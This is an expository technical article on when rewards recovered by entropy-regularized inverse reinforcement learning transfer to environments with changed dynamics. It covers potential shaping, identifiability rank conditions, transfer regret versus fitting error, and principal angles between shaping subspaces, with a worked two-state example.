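# Regret bounds for transferring rewards learned by regularized inverse reinforcement learning to new dynamics

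## What does it mean for a learned reward to transfer, and how is the loss measured?

Inverse reinforcement learning takes recordings of an expert who already acts well and infers a reward function, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, that would make the expert's behavior the best choice. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a given reward and searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects as much of it as possible. The inferred reward is often meant for use in a new environment, which responds differently to the same actions. Regret bounds for reward transfer are theorems that limit how much a policy trained on the inferred reward in the new environment can lose, compared with the best policy for the expert's true reward.

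Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could be used to train a policy for another car in another city. If the second car is heavier, a program that copies the first driver's pedal movements (behavioral cloning) will brake too late. A reward based on safe distances and steady progress should still make sense, and a policy trained on it in the heavier car can learn to brake earlier. In robotics, the change might be in an object's mass or friction (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026, *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

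*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, begins by describing all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and there are many. Two of these rewards can both make the expert's policy optimal in the first car but make different policies optimal in the second. A learned reward therefore may not transfer, even though Ng and Russell call the reward the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*.

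### The decision problem

The theory uses Markov decision processes. In state s, an agent takes an action a, receives a reward r(s,a), and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). P is called the transition law, or the dynamics. A reward t steps away has weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. When a reward is transferred from a source environment, where the expert acts, to a target environment, the theory assumes that the states and actions stay the same and only P changes, which is an idealization for two real cars.

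A toy problem with two states and two actions, both numbered 0 and 1, is small enough to work out in full. It is a single-source version of an example by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, with γ = 0.9 and an even chance of starting in either state. In the source, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 and 1 with probability 0.25, whatever the agent does. In the target, an agent in state 0 stays there by taking action 0 and crosses to state 1 by taking action 1, and state 1 has no exit. The expert's true reward, r^E, is 1 for each step in state 1 and nothing in state 0. (The paper's printed formula for the target law has s = 1 where s = 0 is needed. The law described here reproduces the paper's numbers.)

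Much of the theory becomes simpler after a change of variable, from the policy to its occupancy measure:

μ^π(s,a) = (1−γ) E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ 1{sₜ = s, aₜ = a} ].

The occupancy measure μ(s,a) is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state-action pair, normalized by the factor 1−γ so that the entries sum to one. In the toy source, state 0 has weight 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.725 under every policy, and the policy determines only how that weight is divided between the two actions. If every state has positive weight, policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, since dividing μ(s,a) by the total weight of s recovers π(a|s).

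Which occupancy measures are possible depends on P. Let E be the operator that copies a function of the state onto state-action pairs, (Ev)(s,a) = v(s), and let (Pv)(s,a) be the expected value of v at the next state. If ν₀ is the distribution of starting states, the possible occupancy measures are exactly the nonnegative solutions of

(E − γP)ᵀμ = (1−γ)ν₀.

In words, the weight of a state equals what starts there plus the discounted weight that flows in.

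The agent's objective in a regularized Markov decision process is

J(r,μ) = ⟨r,μ⟩ − h̄(μ).

The first term is the sum of r(s,a)μ(s,a), the expected reward. The second is the average, over the states the policy visits, of a strictly convex function h of the action probabilities. The usual choice for h is −τ times the Shannon entropy −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). The agent then earns a bonus for randomness, and the temperature τ sets its size. The optimal policy has the softmax form

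π*(a|s) = exp(q*(s,a)/τ) / Σ_a′ exp(q*(s,a′)/τ),

where q*(s,a) is the best regularized value the agent can still reach after taking a in s. If one action is better than another by 1, then at τ = 1 the agent picks it about 2.7 times as often, and at τ = 0.1 about 22,000 times as often. Real experts do not always take the single best action either, and the entropy term is a rough model of that.

It also guarantees a single optimal policy for each reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that if h is strictly convex in the action probabilities, then h̄ is strictly convex in the occupancy measure. The possible occupancy measures form a closed, bounded, convex set, so J has a maximum on it. The maximizer is unique because if there were two, J would be higher at the point halfway between them. *Regularized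 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the same uniqueness state by state, through Bellman equations, for strongly convex h. RL_P(r) denotes the optimal occupancy measure under reward r and law P.

Without a regularizer, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any expert's behavior. The entropy term makes the optimal policy unique, so a constant reward is consistent only with an expert who picks actions uniformly at random. Uniqueness also means that "the policy trained on the learned reward" is a single policy, whose performance a theorem can bound.

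### The inverse problem and potential shaping

Given an expert with occupancy measure μ^E, the inverse problem asks for a reward r with RL_P(r) = μ^E. As an optimization problem, it reads

min over r of max over μ of ⟨r, μ − μ^E⟩ − h̄(μ).

The inner maximum equals the expert's shortfall from the best possible score under r, up to a term that does not involve r. Minimizing over r therefore selects a reward under which the expert is least suboptimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show that if some reward in the allowed class makes the expert optimal, the solutions are exactly the rewards in that class that do so.

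There are always many such rewards. In the toy target, for example, we can add two terms to any reward: a bonus of 1 for every step in state 1 and a penalty of 9 for crossing into it. An agent that stays in state 0 gains nothing from the change. An agent that crosses loses 9 and then, from the next step on, receives 1 per step forever, which is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 9, so its net gain is 0 no matter when it crosses. An agent that starts in state 1 gets the same extra amount whatever it does. From either starting state, the change adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so it cannot alter which policy is best.

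This is potential shaping, which picks any number v(s) for each state and adds v(s) − γ(Pv)(s,a) to the reward. The toll comes from v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 10. (Many texts write γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, which is the same with Φ = −v, before averaging over the next state.) In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) introduced potential shaping to speed up learning with extra rewards that leave the optimal policy unchanged. They also proved that, without further knowledge of the decision process, no other change except multiplying the reward by a positive number is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy. In the regularized setting with a fixed temperature, even multiplication can change the policy, since doubling the reward has the same effect on the policy as halving τ.

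For occupancy measures the proof takes one line. For every μ that is possible under P,

⟨(E − γP)v, μ⟩ = ⟨v, (E − γP)ᵀμ⟩ = (1−γ)⟨v, ν₀⟩,

and the right-hand side does not contain μ. The set of all such changes is the shaping subspace, U_P = im(E − γP), where "im" stands for the image, everything the operator can produce. It has one dimension per state, inside a space of rewards with one dimension per state-action pair.

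Transfer is difficult only because U_P depends on the transition law. The vectors below list the toy rewards in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), with the state first in each pair. In the target, the shaping changes are the vectors (a, 10a − 9b, b, b) for any numbers a and b, and the toll is the case a = 0, b = 1. In the source, they are the vectors (a, a, b, b), which are all the rewards that depend only on the state, so they don't include the toll. With the toll added under the source law, an agent that takes action 1 in state 0 would incur the penalty of 9 without becoming more likely to reach state 1, so it would mostly stop taking that action.

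Different laws can still share a shaping subspace. Any toy law in which the next state doesn't depend on the current state or the action gives the same plane as the source, whether state 0 comes up 75% or 25% of the time. Every U_P also contains the constant rewards, because setting v(s) = c/(1−γ) in every state makes v(s) minus γ times the expected next value equal to c. Watching an expert therefore can't reveal whether it gets an extra 5 points on every step, but this ambiguity is harmless because no policy in any environment depends on those points.

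Another reward in the ambiguous set is more of a problem for transfer. Let V* be the expert's optimal value function in the source. With Shannon entropy, subtracting (E − γP)V* from the true reward leaves exactly τ log π^E(a|s), the scaled logarithm of the expert's own policy. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use rewards of this form to show that fitting a policy to the data by maximum likelihood is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning. Such a reward fits the expert perfectly, but an agent trained on it reproduces π^E under any transition law, because the reward and the entropy bonus together penalize every departure from that policy and nothing else. Transferring this reward therefore amounts to transferring the cloned policy, including its late braking.

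### Distance between rewards

Because of shaping, the ordinary distance between two rewards means little. Two rewards can be far apart as lists of numbers and produce the same behavior. The quotient distance removes the part that does not matter. It is the distance that remains after the best possible adjustment by elements of a chosen subspace V:

‖[r]_V − [r′]_V‖₂ = min over u in V of ‖r − r′ + u‖₂.

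Geometrically, it is the length of the component of r − r′ perpendicular to V. The two choices of V that matter for transfer are the shaping subspace U_P of a particular law and the line of constant rewards.

In the toy problem, suppose that an algorithm returns r̂ = −r^E, the true reward with its sign reversed. As vectors, r^E = (0, 0, 1, 1) and r̂ = (0, 0, −1, −1) are √8 ≈ 2.83 apart, or 2 apart modulo constants. They are equivalent in the source, where their distance modulo the shaping subspace is 0, because they differ only by a function of the state. In the target they are well separated, with a distance of 1.51 modulo that problem's shaping subspace.

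### Transfer regret and fitting error

For any occupancy measure μ that is possible under P, let SubOpt_P(r,μ) be the best value of J under r minus the value that μ achieves. The transfer regret of a learned reward r̂ in a target with law P is

SubOpt_P(r^E, RL_P(r̂)).

To compute the regret, one would train an optimal policy for the learned reward r̂ in the target environment, score that policy with the expert's true reward, and subtract the result from the best possible score. The definition assumes that training finds an optimal policy for r̂, so the regret measures only the loss caused by having the wrong reward.

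A learned reward is ε-transferable to a set of transition laws if its transfer regret is at most ε under every law in the set. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) introduced this definition because a reward estimated from finitely many demonstrations cannot achieve exact transfer, where ε = 0. Villin and colleagues use the same quantity for tasks with a fixed number of steps, taking the worst regret over a finite list of environments.

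In the toy target at τ = 1, the reversed reward has a large transfer regret of 0.481. A policy trained on r̂ avoids state 1 and takes the crossing with probability of about 4% at each step, while the best policy for the true reward takes it with probability 79%. The policy trained on r̂ spends 64% of its discounted time in state 1, compared with 94% for the best policy. About 0.302 of the regret is lost reward. The remaining 0.179 is lost entropy, because the policy trained on r̂ is also less random where randomness earns a bonus. Regret here always means regularized regret, so some of it may be lost entropy rather than worse performance on the task.

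The paper reports the same regret as 4.81. The two figures differ by a factor of 1/(1−γ), which is 10 here. An occupancy measure sums to one, so J is a weighted average over steps. The ordinary discounted value is a weighted sum over steps, with weights 1, γ, γ², … that add up to 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99 the factor would be 100. Whether a regret of 0.05 is small or large therefore depends on the convention, and results for tasks with a fixed number of steps usually sum over the steps without averaging.

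Nobody can compute the transfer regret in practice, because it involves r^E, which is unknown. What an algorithm can estimate from demonstrations is the fitting error ε̂, the expert's suboptimality under the learned reward in the source environment with law P⁰:

SubOpt_P⁰(r̂, μ^E) ≤ ε̂.

With several source environments, the inequality has to hold in each of them. The formula resembles the one for transfer regret, but fitting error evaluates the expert's behavior with the learned reward in the source, while transfer regret evaluates the learned behavior with the expert's reward in the target. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) show that, with Shannon entropy and a fixed number of steps, the fitting error equals τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the expert's trajectories in the source and those of the policy that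 r̂ produces there. A small fitting error therefore indicates good imitation in the source, but by itself it gives no information about any other transition law.

The toy problem is an extreme case of this. Actions have no effect in the source, so an expert with entropy in the objective picks them at random, and the reversed reward predicts exactly that behavior. Its fitting error is zero, and more demonstrations from the source could not rule it out. The cloned policy, which also picks actions at random, does much better in the target. It crosses to state 1 soon enough that its regret is only 0.018, compared with 0.481 for the reversed reward. Ng and Russell's claim holds for the expert's true reward but can fail badly for a reward that merely explains the expert's behavior. Whether it fails depends on how the shaping subspaces of the source and the target lie relative to each other.

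## When does a learned reward transfer exactly?

If we know the expert's policy perfectly, as we would with unlimited demonstrations, we can use linear algebra alone to decide whether every reward that fits the expert also transfers.

### What one expert reveals

With Shannon entropy, the true reward is the scaled logarithm of the expert's policy plus a shaping term built from the optimal value function V*:

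r = τ log π^E + (E − γP)V*.

The expert's behavior determines the first term on the right. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proved that this behavior does not restrict V*. For any function v of the state, the reward τ log π^E + (E − γP)v makes π^E optimal and has v as its optimal value function. The rewards that fit the expert are therefore exactly r^E + U_P. Potential shaping always preserves the optimal policy, and the new part of the result is that no other change to the reward preserves it at a fixed temperature.

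A count of unknowns agrees with this. With n states and k actions, a reward has nk entries, but a policy has n(k − 1) free entries because the probabilities in each state sum to one. That leaves n unknowns, one for each entry of v.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) extended the result to every steep regularizer, meaning one whose gradient grows without limit as the probability of any action goes to zero. If every state has positive weight, a steep regularizer keeps every entry of the optimal occupancy measure above zero. We can then move slightly from μ^E, forwards or backwards, in any direction d that satisfies the flow constraints (E − γP)ᵀd = 0. The objective has zero slope in all of these directions at a maximum, so r − ∇h̄(μ^E) is perpendicular to them. The vectors perpendicular to every such d form the image of E − γP, which is U_P. Every reward that fits the expert, including the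 true one, therefore lies in ∇h̄(μ^E) + U_P, and any two of them differ only by shaping.

Steepness matters even with one state and two actions with rewards 0 and 2. An expert regularized by Shannon entropy at τ = 1 takes the better action 88% of the time, and the logarithm of the odds equals the reward gap of 2. If the regularizer is instead half the squared length of the probability vector, which is not steep, the expert always takes the better action for any gap of 1 or more, so its behavior gives only a lower limit on the gap. A binding safety constraint has a similar effect. If a rule caps the better action at 75%, even the entropy-regularized expert takes it 75% of the time for every gap above log 3 (about 1.1).

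Exact transfer can also fail when the reward depends on the next state. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) considers such rewards, for which only the average over next states affects behavior. In the toy source, where state 0 comes up 75% of the time, a bonus of 1 for arriving in state 0 and a penalty of 3 for arriving in state 1 average out to zero, so they do not affect the expert's behavior. In the target, from state 0, they reward staying and penalize crossing, and any multiple of them would fit the source equally well. The paper proves that a reward of this kind can fit the source and still take any average value wherever the target's transition probabilities differ. Positive results on exact transfer therefore assume that the expert's reward is a function of state and action that stays the same when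 P changes.

An algorithm can always use some convention to pick one reward from r^E + U_P. For example, *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives error guarantees for estimating a particular least-squares choice. But there is no general reason to expect any such convention to pick the expert's own reward.

### What a second expert adds

Now let two experts with the same reward act under different laws, P⁰ and P¹. The behavior of one narrows the reward to r^E + U_P⁰ and the behavior of the other to r^E + U_P¹, so a reward that fits both lies in

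r^E + (U_P⁰ ∩ U_P¹).

The intersection always contains the constant rewards. If it contains nothing else, every reward that fits both experts transfers exactly to every target.

Cao and colleagues stated this condition in terms of pairs of value functions, which made it awkward to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into the rank of a matrix. The derivation has two steps. First, E − γP has rank |S|, the number of states. If (E − γP)v were zero, then v(s) would equal γ times an average of the entries of v, for every s. The largest absolute entry of v would be at most γ times itself, which forces v = 0. Second, the dimension of an intersection is the sum of the two dimensions minus the dimension of the combined span, so

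dim(U_P⁰ ∩ U_P¹) = 2|S| − rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹].

The intersection is the line of constants exactly when its dimension is 1, which gives the rank condition

rank[E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1.

In the toy problem, the source's shaping changes are (a, a, b, b) and the target's are (a, 10a − 9b, b, b). A vector with both forms must satisfy a = 10a − 9b, so a = b and the vector is constant. The rank is 3, as required. Observing an expert in each environment would therefore determine the reward up to a constant. The source expert acts at random, but that still shows that the reward doesn't favor either action there.

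Most pairs of transition laws satisfy the rank condition. Rolland and colleagues drew random laws with 18 states and 5 actions, and found the required rank of 35 in all 100 trials. The condition also held for two versions of a 100-cell grid in which the agent moves to a random neighboring cell instead of the intended one, with probability 0.2 in one version and 0.4 in the other. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) later proved that the pairs that satisfy the condition are dense, meaning that any pair that fails has passing pairs arbitrarily close to it. With finite data, however, a pair that barely passes can be almost as bad as one that fails.

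### One target or a whole neighborhood

If the target's law P is known in advance, the reward can transfer exactly even when the source experts leave more than a constant undetermined, as long as the remaining ambiguity does not change the optimal policy in that target. This requires U_P⁰ ∩ U_P¹ to lie inside U_P, a condition that Rolland and colleagues express as an equality between ranks and prove necessary and sufficient. Equivalently, observing another expert in the target would not narrow down the reward further.

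With one source, exact transfer requires U_P⁰ to lie inside U_P. Both have dimension |S|, so they must be the same subspace. The toy source meets this condition for the target where state 0 comes up 25% of the time regardless of the action, but not for the target where the agent controls the crossing.

The weaker requirement is useful when part of the state is exogenous, like the weather, and evolves from its own past whatever the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of experts can then determine the reward up to a constant, because a reward that depends only on the weather adds the same amount to the value of every policy and so belongs to the shaping subspace of every such environment. Such a reward also doesn't change which policy is optimal in any target where the weather stays outside the agent's control. In a 400-state grid with wind, using more than four experts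 under different wind distributions did not narrow the reward further, and the reward learned from four produced the optimal policy under a wind distribution that none of them had faced.

Those wind environments are a small subset of all possible transition laws. Often we want a guarantee for every law near the source, because we don't know exactly how the target will differ. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) prove that, with a steep and strictly convex regularizer, exact transfer to all laws in a neighborhood of P⁰ is possible if and only if every reward that fits the expert equals r^E plus a constant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) restate this for any full-dimensional set of laws, meaning a set that contains a small ball of laws around some point.

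A reward that differs from r^E by a constant transfers to every law in the set, because adding a constant never affects behavior. Conversely, a reward that transfers to every law in the set must differ from r^E by an element of the shaping subspace U_P of every law P in the set. To prove that this difference is constant, it is enough to find two laws in the set whose shaping subspaces share only the constants.

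The proof begins with two extreme laws that may lie far outside the set. Arrange the states in a line. Under one law, action 1 stays put and action 2 moves one state along, stopping at the end. Under the other law the actions swap roles. Write Dv for the function whose value at each state is v at the next state along. If potentials v and w produce the same shaping change under the two laws, then

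v − γv = w − γDw and v − γDv = w − γw.

Adding the equations and writing d = v − w gives 2d = γ(d + Dd). The largest absolute entry of d is then at most γ times itself, so d = 0 and v = w. The equation on the left reduces to v = Dv, so v is constant along the line, and the two laws share only the constants.

To get back inside the set, we start from any law there and mix in a small fraction t of each extreme law. At t = 1 the rank condition holds, so some (2|S| − 1) × (2|S| − 1) block of the matrix has a nonzero determinant. That determinant is a polynomial in t, so it has finitely many zeros, and we can avoid them with t as small as we like.

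A single expert with an unrestricted reward class therefore cannot guarantee exact transfer, even to a tiny neighborhood of the source, because U_P⁰ has dimension |S| and the constants have dimension 1. For example, suppose action 0 in state 0 keeps the agent there with probability 0.75 in the toy source and 0.75 + δ in the target. The reward −K r^E fits the source expert perfectly for every K. If K is much larger than 1/δ, an agent trained on this reward in the target almost always takes action 0 in state 0, while for small δ the best policy under r^E is still nearly random. At τ = 1 the transfer regret is about 0.5 however small δ is, and nearly all of it comes from lost entropy. The example needs enormous rewards, so a cap on their size would limit the regret.

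### Restricting the reward class

Instead of using a second expert, one can rule out most rewards in advance. Suppose the reward is r = Φw, where the columns of Φ are known features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) show that a single expert determines the reward exactly if the span of the features meets U_P⁰ only at zero. If the transition law is known, another rank calculation checks this condition.

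The most common restriction is to rewards that depend only on the state. Adding (E − γP)v to such a reward keeps it state-only exactly when the expected next value (Pv)(s,a) is the same for every action a in each state s. Cao and colleagues prove that one expert therefore determines a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constants are the only functions v with this property. This means the actions must differ enough in where they take the agent. The toy target satisfies the condition, because staying and crossing lead to different states. The toy source fails it completely, and the restriction does not exclude the harmful reversed reward from earlier, which is state-only. Rolland and colleagues point out that two experts in one environment, with different discount factors, determine an unrestricted reward up to a constant if and only if the same condition holds.

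The transfer guarantee of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning also relies on state-only rewards. This method, by Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine, trains a reward model to distinguish the expert's behavior from that of a learning policy. The guarantee also requires the dynamics to be decomposable. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either in one step from some common state, and the dynamics are decomposable if chains of such links connect all the states. This condition fails for a piece that must move to an adjacent square of a chessboard at every turn, because the piece alternates between black and white squares. A bonus of 1 on white squares and a penalty of γ on black ones then cancel out, but they would mislead an agent in an environment where the piece may stand still.

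Cao and colleagues found that Fu and colleagues had not stated precisely what role actions play in the decomposability condition, and that on some readings the condition is too weak. In the toy source, for example, both states are linked because they are reachable from state 0, but the actions have no effect, so the expert's behavior reveals nothing about a state-only reward. In the corrected version, decomposability is necessary and sufficient if transitions are deterministic, or if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as it has possible next states.

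Kareem Amin, Nan Jiang and Satinder Singh (2017) also assumed a state-only reward, but they relied on choosing suitable environments. According to Cao and colleagues, observing the expert in several such environments determines the reward up to a shift and a positive scale. The scale remains unknown because the expert's objective has no entropy term.

Whether a state-only reward is plausible depends on the task. Hard braking is uncomfortable in itself, so a driver's reward may well depend on the action. The expert's policy offers a partial check. Cao and colleagues show that a state-only reward can explain it only if one function v satisfies

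τ[log π^E(a|s) − log π^E(a₀|s)] = γ[(Pv)(s,a) − (Pv)(s,a₀)]

for every state and action, with a₀ a fixed reference action. There are usually more equations than unknowns, so many policies fail the check. Passing it does not prove that the true reward is state-only.

### Counterfactuals in economics

Economists faced the same problem in predicting how people would respond to a new policy. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when the policy does, so a model of their old behavior is a poor guide. Cao and colleagues give this critique as a reason to recover the rewards themselves. The economic counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning is dynamic discrete choice, which infers payoffs from sequences of decisions. Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues showed that data can leave these payoffs undetermined and still determine some counterfactuals,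 which are predictions for changed conditions. Similarly, the requirement that U_P⁰ ∩ U_P¹ lie inside U_P allows the reward to remain undetermined as long as the prediction under the new transition law is determined.

Rolland and colleagues tested both routes on a standard model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates exogenously. The model has 400 states, so the rank condition requires 799. With two experts, facing productivity shocks of standard deviation 0.02 and 0.04, the rank was only 552, which leaves a 248-dimensional space of reward changes undetermined. The test for a single target still succeeded when the target's shocks had standard deviation 0.6, at least fifteen times the experts'. When they assumed instead that the firm's payoff combines three known features (sales, capital after depreciation, and investment), the two experts were enough to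 determine the payoff exactly, including the constant. This result depends on that assumption being correct.

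## Why is the exact test not enough with finite data, and what do principal angles add?

The tests for exact transfer assume that we know each expert's policy perfectly. With finitely many demonstrations, we can only find a reward under which the experts are nearly optimal. Even if two experts are very close to optimal under this reward and their environments pass the rank condition, the reward can still fail badly in a third environment. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show this by adding a second source to the toy problem.

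### Two sources that are hard to tell apart

In the first source, with law P⁰, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 whatever the agent does. In the second, with law P¹, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it to 0.25 + β. The number β, between 0 and 0.75, sets how much control the agent has. The rest is as before, with γ = 0.9, τ = 1 and the reversed reward −r^E as the learned reward.

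The two sources satisfy the rank condition for every β above 0. With the rewards listed in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), the shaping changes in the second source are the linear combinations of (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1 − γβ, 1, 0, 0). Shaping changes in the first source have equal first and second entries. A linear combination of the two vectors has equal first and second entries only if the coefficient of the second vector is zero, so the two subspaces share only the constants. Exact knowledge of both policies would therefore determine r^E up to a constant and rule out −r^E.

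To see how the policies would do this, consider the log-odds with which each expert prefers action 1 to action 0 in state 0. In the first source, both actions lead to the same future, so the log-odds equal r(0,1) − r(0,0). In the second source they equal

r(0,1) − r(0,0) + γβ[V(1) − V(0)],

where V is the optimal value function there. Subtracting the first expert's log-odds from the second's and dividing by γβ tells us how much better it is to be in state 1 than in state 0. At β = 0.01 we are dividing by 0.009, which multiplies any error in the log-odds by 111.

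At β = 0.01, the second expert takes action 0 in state 0 49.8% of the time. Under the reversed reward, it would do so 50.2% of the time. If we observe 10,000 of these choices, the measured frequency has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 0.4-point difference between the two rates. Even if we knew the first expert's policy exactly, the estimate of V(1) − V(0) would have the wrong sign about one time in three.

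| β | Second expert takes action 0 in state 0 | Reversed reward predicts | Fitting error in the second source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8% | 50.2% | 0.000011 |
| 0.1 | 47.6% | 52.4% | 0.0013 |
| 0.75 | 28.6% | 76.7% | 0.18 |

The fitting error in the first source is still zero. In the second source, it is the share of discounted time that the expert spends in state 0, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's action probabilities there and the predicted ones. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this error is at most proportional to β, but for small β it falls with the square of β, as the first two rows of the table suggest.

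The transfer regret is still 0.481 for every β, because neither the learned reward nor the target has changed. At β = 0.01, the regret is more than 40,000 times the fitting error.

Restricting the class to state-only rewards does not help either. The second source passes the exact test for that class at any β above 0, because the two actions in state 0 have different next-state probabilities. But with finite data, we would again have to divide a noisy estimate by γβ.

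### From a yes-or-no test to an angle

We need to measure by how much two sources pass the rank condition. The determinant that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use to verify the condition in this example is not a reliable measure, because it depends on the matrices used to describe the shaping subspaces as well as on the subspaces themselves. It equals βγ(1 − γ), which is 0.0009 at β = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Raising γ to 0.99 would make the determinant nine times smaller, even though the two subspaces would be slightly further apart.

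The geometry of the toy problem suggests a better measure, the angle between the shaping subspaces. Rewards in this problem have four entries, so if we ignore constants they form a three-dimensional space. Each shaping subspace is a line in this space, and the rewards that fit one expert exactly form a parallel line through r^E. If we allow a small fitting error, this line thickens into a tube. The lines for the two experts cross only at r^E, but their tubes overlap in a region around it, which gets longer as the lines get closer to parallel. The reversed reward lies on the first line, at a distance of 2 from r^E, and for small β it is also inside the second tube.

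Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also draw the example's occupancy measures. The probability distributions over four state-action pairs form a tetrahedron, and the occupancy measures possible under each transition law form a flat slice of it, perpendicular to that law's shaping line. When β is small, the two slices are almost parallel, so both experts leave nearly the same direction of the reward unobserved.

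With more states, the shaping subspaces have more dimensions, and one angle no longer describes how they lie relative to each other. Principal angles, which Jordan introduced in 1875 according to *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (2012), handle this case. Take two subspaces V and W of the same dimension m. First find a unit vector v₁ in V and a unit vector w₁ in W with the smallest possible angle between them. This angle is θ₁. Then repeat the search among the vectors of V perpendicular to v₁ and the vectors of W perpendicular to w₁, which gives θ₂, and continue until there are m angles. As a formula,

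cos θᵢ = max ⟨v, w⟩ over unit vectors v in V and w in W, with ⟨v, vⱼ⟩ = ⟨w, wⱼ⟩ = 0 for every j < i.

The angles lie between 0° and 90° and are listed from smallest to largest. For example, two adjacent walls of a room meet in a vertical line. Both planes contain that line, so θ₁ = 0, and θ₂ is the ordinary angle between the walls.

The principal angles between two transition laws are those between their shaping subspaces, θᵢ(P, P′) = θᵢ(U_P, U_P′), with one angle for each state. They depend only on the laws and γ, so anyone with a simulator of both environments can compute them before collecting demonstrations.

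The first angle is always zero because both subspaces contain the constant rewards, so we can choose the same constant unit vector for v₁ and w₁. The remaining angles compare the parts of the two subspaces that are perpendicular to the constants.

More generally, *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) notes that the number of zero angles equals the dimension of the intersection. When an angle is zero, vᵢ and wᵢ are the same vector, so that vector lies in both subspaces, and the vectors found at different steps are perpendicular. The second angle is therefore positive exactly when the subspaces share only the constants, which is the rank condition. In the investment model of Rolland and colleagues, the first 248 of the 400 angles are zero.

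The regret bounds use the second angle between two sources and the largest angle between a source and a target. The toy problem has only two angles, so the second is also the largest, but in bigger problems the second and largest angles can differ greatly. Villin and colleagues used both angles to construct test problems with 20 states. They ran an evolutionary search for sets of ten deterministic laws with prescribed angles. For the "equivalent" sets, they drove the largest angle between laws to zero, so that the shaping subspaces coincide. For the "similar" sets, they pushed only the second angle towards zero, which leaves the later angles free. For the "uniformly diverse" sets, they aimed for a second angle of 45° between every pair of laws.

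### Computing the angles

Nobody has to carry out the recursive search. *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* credits Björck and Golub with a method based on the singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization:

1. Write E − γP⁰ and E − γP¹ as matrices with one row per state-action pair and one column per state.
2. Replace the columns of each matrix by perpendicular unit vectors that span the same subspace. Call the results Q₀ and Q₁.
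3. Compute the singular values of Q₀ᵀQ₁. In decreasing order, they are cos θ₁, cos θ₂ and so on.

*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) derives this from the recursive definition. Every unit vector in the first subspace has the form Q₀a for some unit vector a, and every unit vector in the second has the form Q₁b for some unit vector b. Their inner product is aᵀ(Q₀ᵀQ₁)b, and its largest value over all unit vectors a and b is the largest singular value of Q₀ᵀQ₁. If a and b must also be perpendicular to the earlier maximizers, the largest value is the next singular value.

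In the toy problem, Q₀ can have the columns ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1). For β = 0.75, Q₁ has the same first column, and its second column is about (−0.008, 0.819, −0.406, −0.406). The product Q₀ᵀQ₁ is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.81, so the principal angles are 0° and 36°.

Small angles are hard to compute accurately from their cosines, which are all close to 1. At β = 0.01 the second cosine is 0.99998, and a little rounding would make the computed angle zero. The sines are safer to compute. They are the singular values of (I − Q₁Q₁ᵀ)Q₀ (*Lambda admissible subspaces of self adjoint matrices*, 2026), whose columns are the first subspace's basis vectors minus their projections onto the second subspace. The largest singular value is the sine of the largest angle.

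### The angle in the example

The toy problem is small enough to find θ₂ by hand for every β. Write x = γβ. Apart from constants, the first source's shaping subspace is the line through u = ½(1, 1, −1, −1), which has length 1. For the second source, we take (1 − x, 1, 0, 0) and subtract its average entry, (2 − x)/4, from each entry. The resulting vector has squared length

(1 − x)² + 1 − (2 − x)²/4 = 1 − x + ¾x²,

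and its inner product with u is 1 − x/2. Dividing the inner product by the length gives

cos θ₂ = (1 − x/2) / √(1 − x + ¾x²).

Since sin² θ₂ = 1 − cos² θ₂, this becomes

sin θ₂ = x / √(2(1 − x + ¾x²)).

The sine is about 0.0064 at β = 0.01 (an angle of 0.37°), 0.066 at β = 0.1 (3.8°) and 0.58 at β = 0.75 (36°). For small β it is close to 0.64β, so halving the agent's control over the next state halves the angle.

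The same calculation explains why the reversed reward fits both sources. The difference r^E − (−r^E) is (0, 0, 2, 2), which equals −2u plus a constant, so it lies exactly along the first source's shaping line and has length 2 modulo constants. Its distance from the second source's shaping subspace is 2 sin θ₂, which is only 0.013 at β = 0.01 but 1.17 at β = 0.75.

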